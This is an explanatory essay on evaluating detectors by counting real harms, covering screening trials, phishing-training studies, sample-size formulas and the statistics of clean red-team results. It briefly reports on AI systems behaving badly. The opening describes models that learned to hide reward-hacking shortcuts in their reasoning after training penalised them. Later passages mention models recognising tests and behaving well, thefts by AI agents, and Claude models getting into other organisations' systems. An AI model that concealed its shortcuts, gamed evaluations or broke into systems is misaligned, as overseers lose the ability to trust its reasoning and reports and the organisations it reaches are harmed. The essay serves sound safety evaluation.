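Before the penalty, a model's written reasoning was a fairly good guide to whether it was taking shortcuts. The penalty changed what the model wrote as well as what it did, so the same text became a much worse guide. Prentice's last criterion failed because reasoning that showed no shortcuts meant something different once training had rewarded it. Google gives this as a reason for not deliberately penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

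## What an evaluation by outcomes requires

A developer can train a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, but it is much harder to make break-ins or injuries disappear from a count without preventing some of them. An evaluation that measures such outcomes needs six parts:

1. A named harm, such as a death from breast cancer or a break-in, which the evaluators choose before they see any results.
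2. A count of that harm among everyone the detector covers, not only among the cases it finds.
3. A comparison with similar people, companies or programs without the detector.
4. Analysis by assignment, which means comparing the groups as the evaluators formed them, whoever actually used the detector.
5. Follow-up that is equally long for both groups and gives the harm time to happen.
6. A count of the harm that people do by acting on findings.

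Many studies of detectors lack even the first part. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict cancer from health records. They measured "clinical utility" by how concentrated cancer cases were among the people flagged. For pancreatic cancer, the flagged group had 15 times the average rate, compared with about five times for people who carry known risk genes. This could help doctors decide whom to scan, but it doesn't show that scanning would save any lives. To support early detection, the paper compares five-year survival of 44% for early pancreatic cancer with 3% for late, but lead time and length bias would both widen that gap.

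The harm from acting on findings can also take years to appear. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings. After a correct all-clear, 77% of women came back for later screening, but only 61% did after a false alarm that led to an early repeat scan. In other data, women who stayed away after a false alarm had about three times the odds of an interval cancer. Those women may have differed in other ways, but a count of unnecessary biopsies would miss this kind of harm.

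### Designs

Random assignment gives the fairest comparison because, apart from the detector, the groups then differ only by chance. Evaluators can randomise in several ways, and other designs can provide some of the evidence that a randomised trial leaves out.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation | Chance decides which users have the detector | People in one group can affect the other |
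| Cluster randomisation | Chance decides for whole hospitals, companies or programs | It needs many more people |
| Staggered roll-out | Everyone gets the detector, in random order | The comparison ends when the last group joins |
| Holdout | A small random share of users stays on the old version after a launch | A small group suffers few cases of harm |
| Silent running | The detector records its flags but nobody sees them | Nobody acts, so it can't show a benefit |
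| Planted cases | Evaluators insert cases they already know about | Real cases may look different |
| Decoy systems | Fake targets record what attackers do | Attackers may recognise or ignore them |

What to randomise depends on how far a detector's effects spread. A safety classifier acts on one conversation at a time, so a company can randomise its users. A vulnerability finder leads to a patch that protects everyone who installs it, including people in the comparison group, so researchers would have to randomise programs instead. A company that plans to scan 1,000 open-source projects could scan them in random order and compare break-ins through the first 500 with break-ins through the 500 still waiting. It would still scan all 1,000.

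Randomising whole companies makes a trial less precise, because people in the same company tend to have similar outcomes. The number of people needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each company and ρ is a measure of how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 people per company and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs 11 times as many people.

Silent running shows what happens to flagged cases when nobody acts on the flag, but it can't show that a detector prevents harm. Studies of overdiagnosis usually lack this evidence about untreated cases. Silent running suits new detectors whose flags nobody trusts yet, since staff could hardly ignore a credible threat just to collect data. Evaluators can estimate sensitivity with planted cases.

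### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, comes close to having all six parts. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 106,106 women came for routine mammograms at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and only 172 opted out of the trial. A computer randomly assigned the rest to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

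In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

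The software failed on 342 mammograms in the AI group, so radiologists read those in the usual way. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group. This analysis by assignment makes the result more realistic, because the software will sometimes fail in ordinary use too.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The table converts these rates to numbers of women.

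| Result | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false positives. There were 12% fewer interval cancers, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers narrowly showed that AI support was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists, as they had set out to do, but not that it was better. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) still calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant.

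Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and this increase is less likely to be due to chance. But sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so overdiagnosis can raise it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers.

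The two kinds of cancer total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Apart from chance, the 65 extra cancers must be either tumours that would have been detected more than two years later or overdiagnosis. The types of tumour give some support for each explanation. Compared with the control group, AI-supported screening found more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16 versus 6), but no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least abnormal grade.

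A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as suggesting a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is weak evidence because overdiagnosed tumours are also often small and confined. Later screening rounds could help distinguish between the two. If AI mostly found dangerous tumours early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the following years. But the comparison won't settle the question if radiologists use AI for everybody by then.

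The trial also can't show how many lives AI support saves. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, the trial's senior author, Kristina Lång, calls the interval cancer rate a very good surrogate for breast cancer deaths. The rate is a better measure than the number of cancers found, because finding harmless tumours can't lower it. But it would still fall if screening found fatal tumours a year sooner and the women died at the same age.

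### Trials that measured deaths

A few AI trials have counted deaths. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* reviewed all 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by early 2024 and found none with deaths as its main outcome. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) then reported one, with 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. The software estimated each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It warned the doctor when the risk was high, but only for a randomly chosen half of the patients.

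Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That is about one death prevented for every 140 patients, although the plausible range for the relative reduction is 1% to 30%. Most of the difference was among patients with high-risk recordings, who received more intensive care if their doctors got the alerts. One would expect this pattern if the alerts worked.

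There are reasons for caution. Among the high-risk patients, deaths from heart problems fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a drop so large that chance probably exaggerated it. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, notes that several of the researchers had a financial interest in the system. The two groups also shared doctors and wards. If a patient with an alert took an intensive-care bed that a control patient needed, the difference in deaths between the groups would overstate the number of lives saved. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this problem but would require many hospitals.

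A later trial with some of the same researchers found no difference in deaths. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, randomised 13,631 patients at one Taiwanese hospital. Their system alerted doctors to hearts that seemed to pump out too little of their blood with each beat. Doctors newly diagnosed this condition in 1.5% of patients with the alerts and 1.1% without them, using about the same number of heart scans. After 30 days, 4.3% of patients with the alerts and 4.5% without them had died, and the adjusted comparison showed no difference.

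This doesn't refute the earlier trial, because the second system looked for a different problem, 30 days may be too short for treatment of a weak heart to save lives, and the result is compatible with up to 16% fewer deaths. But anyone who judged the second system by its diagnoses would have called it a clear success.

### A trial of phishing training

Security researchers can run trials of this size too. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), studied training meant to teach employees to detect phishing, fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Over eight months, more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system received a simulated phishing email about once a month. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training or, in the control group, only an error page.

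The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. An organisation without a control group could therefore see a large improvement just by sending easier emails.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months among more than 1,300 employees. That figure is a change over time, though, and the analysis only partly removed other influences. One was the arrival of new employees, who in hiring periods made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the people who fell for the emails.

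The phishing research also shows why evaluators should analyse by assignment. In Ho and colleagues' data, employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later. But fewer than a quarter of trained employees completed the material, and they may already have been more careful. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*. Clicking triggers the training, so the people who receive it have already proved susceptible. In their data, employees who engaged with the training page were more persistent clickers than those who dismissed it. Comparing people by what they did with the training can therefore make it look better or worse than it is, but comparing everyone by assigned group avoids both errors.

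Even this trial measured a surrogate outcome, clicks on simulated emails, rather than actual break-ins. Over the eight months, 56% of the employees clicked at least once. If attackers need only one click to get in, a reduction of 1.7 points may not prevent many break-ins.

### How many people a trial needs

The rarer the harm, the larger the trial. If p₁ is the rate of harm without the detector and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

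7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If an injury happens to one user in 10,000 over the course of a trial, and a classifier would prevent a fifth of these injuries, then p₁ is 0.0001, p₂ is 0.00008, and each group needs about 3.5 million users. On average, there would be about 353 injuries in the group without the classifier and 282 in the group with it.

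| Users harmed without the detector | Users needed per group for a 20% reduction |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 350 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.5 billion |

A company whose chatbot has a billion users could run the trial in the second row with less than 1% of them. Finding out who was injured would be harder. If the company learns of only one injury in ten, the trial needs 35 million users per group, which is still possible. But the company might need to link accounts to hospital or police records, and many users would object to that.

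The number of people a trial needs depends even more on the size of the effect than on the rate. A trial of a classifier that prevented half of the injuries would need about 470,000 users per group, but a trial of one that prevented a tenth would need 15 million. This is also why MASAI couldn't measure an effect on deaths. If 3 in 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years of ordinary screening, and AI support would prevent one in 20 of those deaths, each group would need about two million women.

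### What a clean test supports

Developers usually have much less data than this. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make an AI system do something harmful, and developers often cite a test with no harmful answers as evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result is worth. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all come back clean is

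(1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to AdvBench, a well-known benchmark with 520 prompts.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that all 520 are clean | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, that is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost none against a rate of one in 10,000. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about one in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish that limit instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful answers. Kaur still sees some value in safety benchmarks, since they can rule out common failures with relatively few prompts.

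The calculation treats the prompts as independent, but benchmark designers often write many versions of the same idea. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a ρ of 0.1, the formula for clustered trials gives the 520 prompts an effective sample size of about 274. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks against 9,089 real user queries and found clear differences, although the queries came from ordinary use and may not resemble real attacks either.

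A few attempts by skilled testers can reveal more than a fixed list of prompts. How much they reveal depends on how differently the testers' method would perform on unsafe and acceptable models. If a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, a failed campaign cuts those odds by only a third, so a high success rate for attacks doesn't by itself make a test informative.

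To estimate the 90%, the red team has to try its method on a model known to have the problem, much as evaluators plant cases to test a monitor. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. A clean result would also be less informative than the formula suggests if the model recognised the test and behaved well.

Like the benchmark scores of safety classifiers, all these calculations concern harmful answers, not injuries.

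### Is it ethical to withhold protection?

A trial leaves some people without a detector that might have protected them. In the MASAI trial this was easy to justify, because the control group received standard care and nobody knew whether AI support was better. Developers can often justify a trial in the same way by comparing a new version of a detector with the old one. A staggered roll-out is also easy to justify when the developer couldn't have given the detector to everybody at once.

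Organisations often assume, without testing, that a protective measure works. The University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* notes that insurers and regulators often require security practices, such as annual training, that have little public scientific evidence to support them. If a practice turns out to be useless, the people who went without it have lost nothing, and everyone else can stop wasting time on it.

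The objection is much stronger for a classifier that blocks instructions for weapons. The people at risk are mostly strangers who never agreed to take part, so letting users opt out doesn't protect them. A company could keep blocking the clear cases for everyone and randomise only whether to block borderline requests, on which its own reviewers disagree. An independent committee could stop the trial early if outcomes were much worse in one group. Such a trial would measure the effect of moving the threshold, which is often what the company has to decide, but not the effect of the whole classifier.

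### When attackers respond to the trial

Attackers can change their behaviour in response to a trial, which can distort its result. Suppose 500 of 1,000 companies get a new monitor, and 50 break-ins would be expected in each half without it. If the monitor prevents no break-ins but diverts 20 of them to companies without it, the monitored companies will have 30 break-ins and the others will have 70. The trial will seem to show a 57% reduction, although the total is still 100.

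Researchers can check whether the monitor only moves attacks to other companies by varying how many companies they protect. They might install it at 20% of companies in some industries and 80% in others, chosen at random, and compare the total number of break-ins per industry. If attacks only move within an industry, the totals will be about the same. The comparison would miss attackers who move to another industry, so the groups have to be large enough to contain most of the movement.

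Keeping the assignments secret also helps, but someone misusing a chatbot could open several accounts and keep the one with the weakest classifier. That would make the new classifier look more useful than it would be if everyone had it, or less useful if the same person appears in both groups. Attackers may also need months to find a way around a new detector, so a short trial can overstate its benefit. If they would do the same after a full launch, the trial should last long enough for its result to include their adaptation.

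### Harms too rare to count

A trial can't wait for a catastrophe, and a long period without one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, ten years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 26% a year. Kaur argues that when a failure is too rare for any feasible test to detect, developers should admit it and name the other evidence they rely on.

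One option is a surrogate measure that researchers have validated on more common harms and continue to audit. For example, they could test whether a monitor's alerts prevent small thefts by AI agents before relying on the same alerts to prevent large ones. This assumes large thefts would look like small ones, which may be wrong if the agents attempting large thefts are more capable.

Near misses are another source of evidence. The four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems did limited harm, but they show how a more serious failure could begin. Evaluators need to define near misses in advance and look for them without using the detector they are evaluating. Otherwise a better detector will find more near misses and make the situation look worse. Near misses and catastrophes may also have different causes, so halving the number of near misses may not halve the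 number of catastrophes.

Evaluators can then combine the evidence in a model. A simple one is

catastrophes per year = serious attempts per year × share that the detector misses × share of missed attempts that succeed

With 0.5 attempts a year, a detector that misses 20% and a success rate of 10%, the model predicts one catastrophe in 100 years. If each number could be three times higher or lower, the prediction ranges from one in about four years to one in 2,700. The numbers may not be independent, because an attacker who can evade the detector is probably also more likely to succeed.

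Such a wide range can still be useful. If the detector would be worth running even at the low end, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the decision depends on one assumption, such as the share of attempts that the detector misses, evaluators know what to measure next. They should publish their assumptions with the result so that other people can try different ones.

### Scoring that comes closer to outcomes

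Few developers will run a trial for every new version of a detector, but they can choose routine scores that reward more than detection. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the August 2025 final, proof of a vulnerability earned up to two points and a working patch up to six. Later submissions earned fewer points, and inaccurate ones lowered a team's score.

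The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. A system that only reported flaws could not have won, so the scoring encouraged teams to repair them. Scoring patches is one step closer to measuring outcomes than scoring findings alone, but no attacker was ever going to use the planted flaws, and the score didn't depend on whether any user installed a patch.

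Google uses a similar idea for tools that check its programmers' code. Its engineers call a warning an "effective false positive" if the programmer takes no useful action after seeing it. This includes correct warnings that nobody understands and excludes technically wrong ones that lead someone to improve the code. Google expects fewer than 10% of a tool's warnings to be effective false positives. The measure takes little effort to collect, and it penalises tools that produce many correct but useless warnings.

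Google's standard can't detect overtreatment, because it counts every action that looks useful as a success. The curl maintainers repaired at least 25 bugs from Anthropic's scan that were not vulnerabilities, and those reports would all count in the scanner's favour. In South Korea, about 93% of patients diagnosed with thyroid cancer had surgery. If surgery counts as useful action, only about 7% of those diagnoses were effective false positives, so thyroid screening would have met Google's standard.
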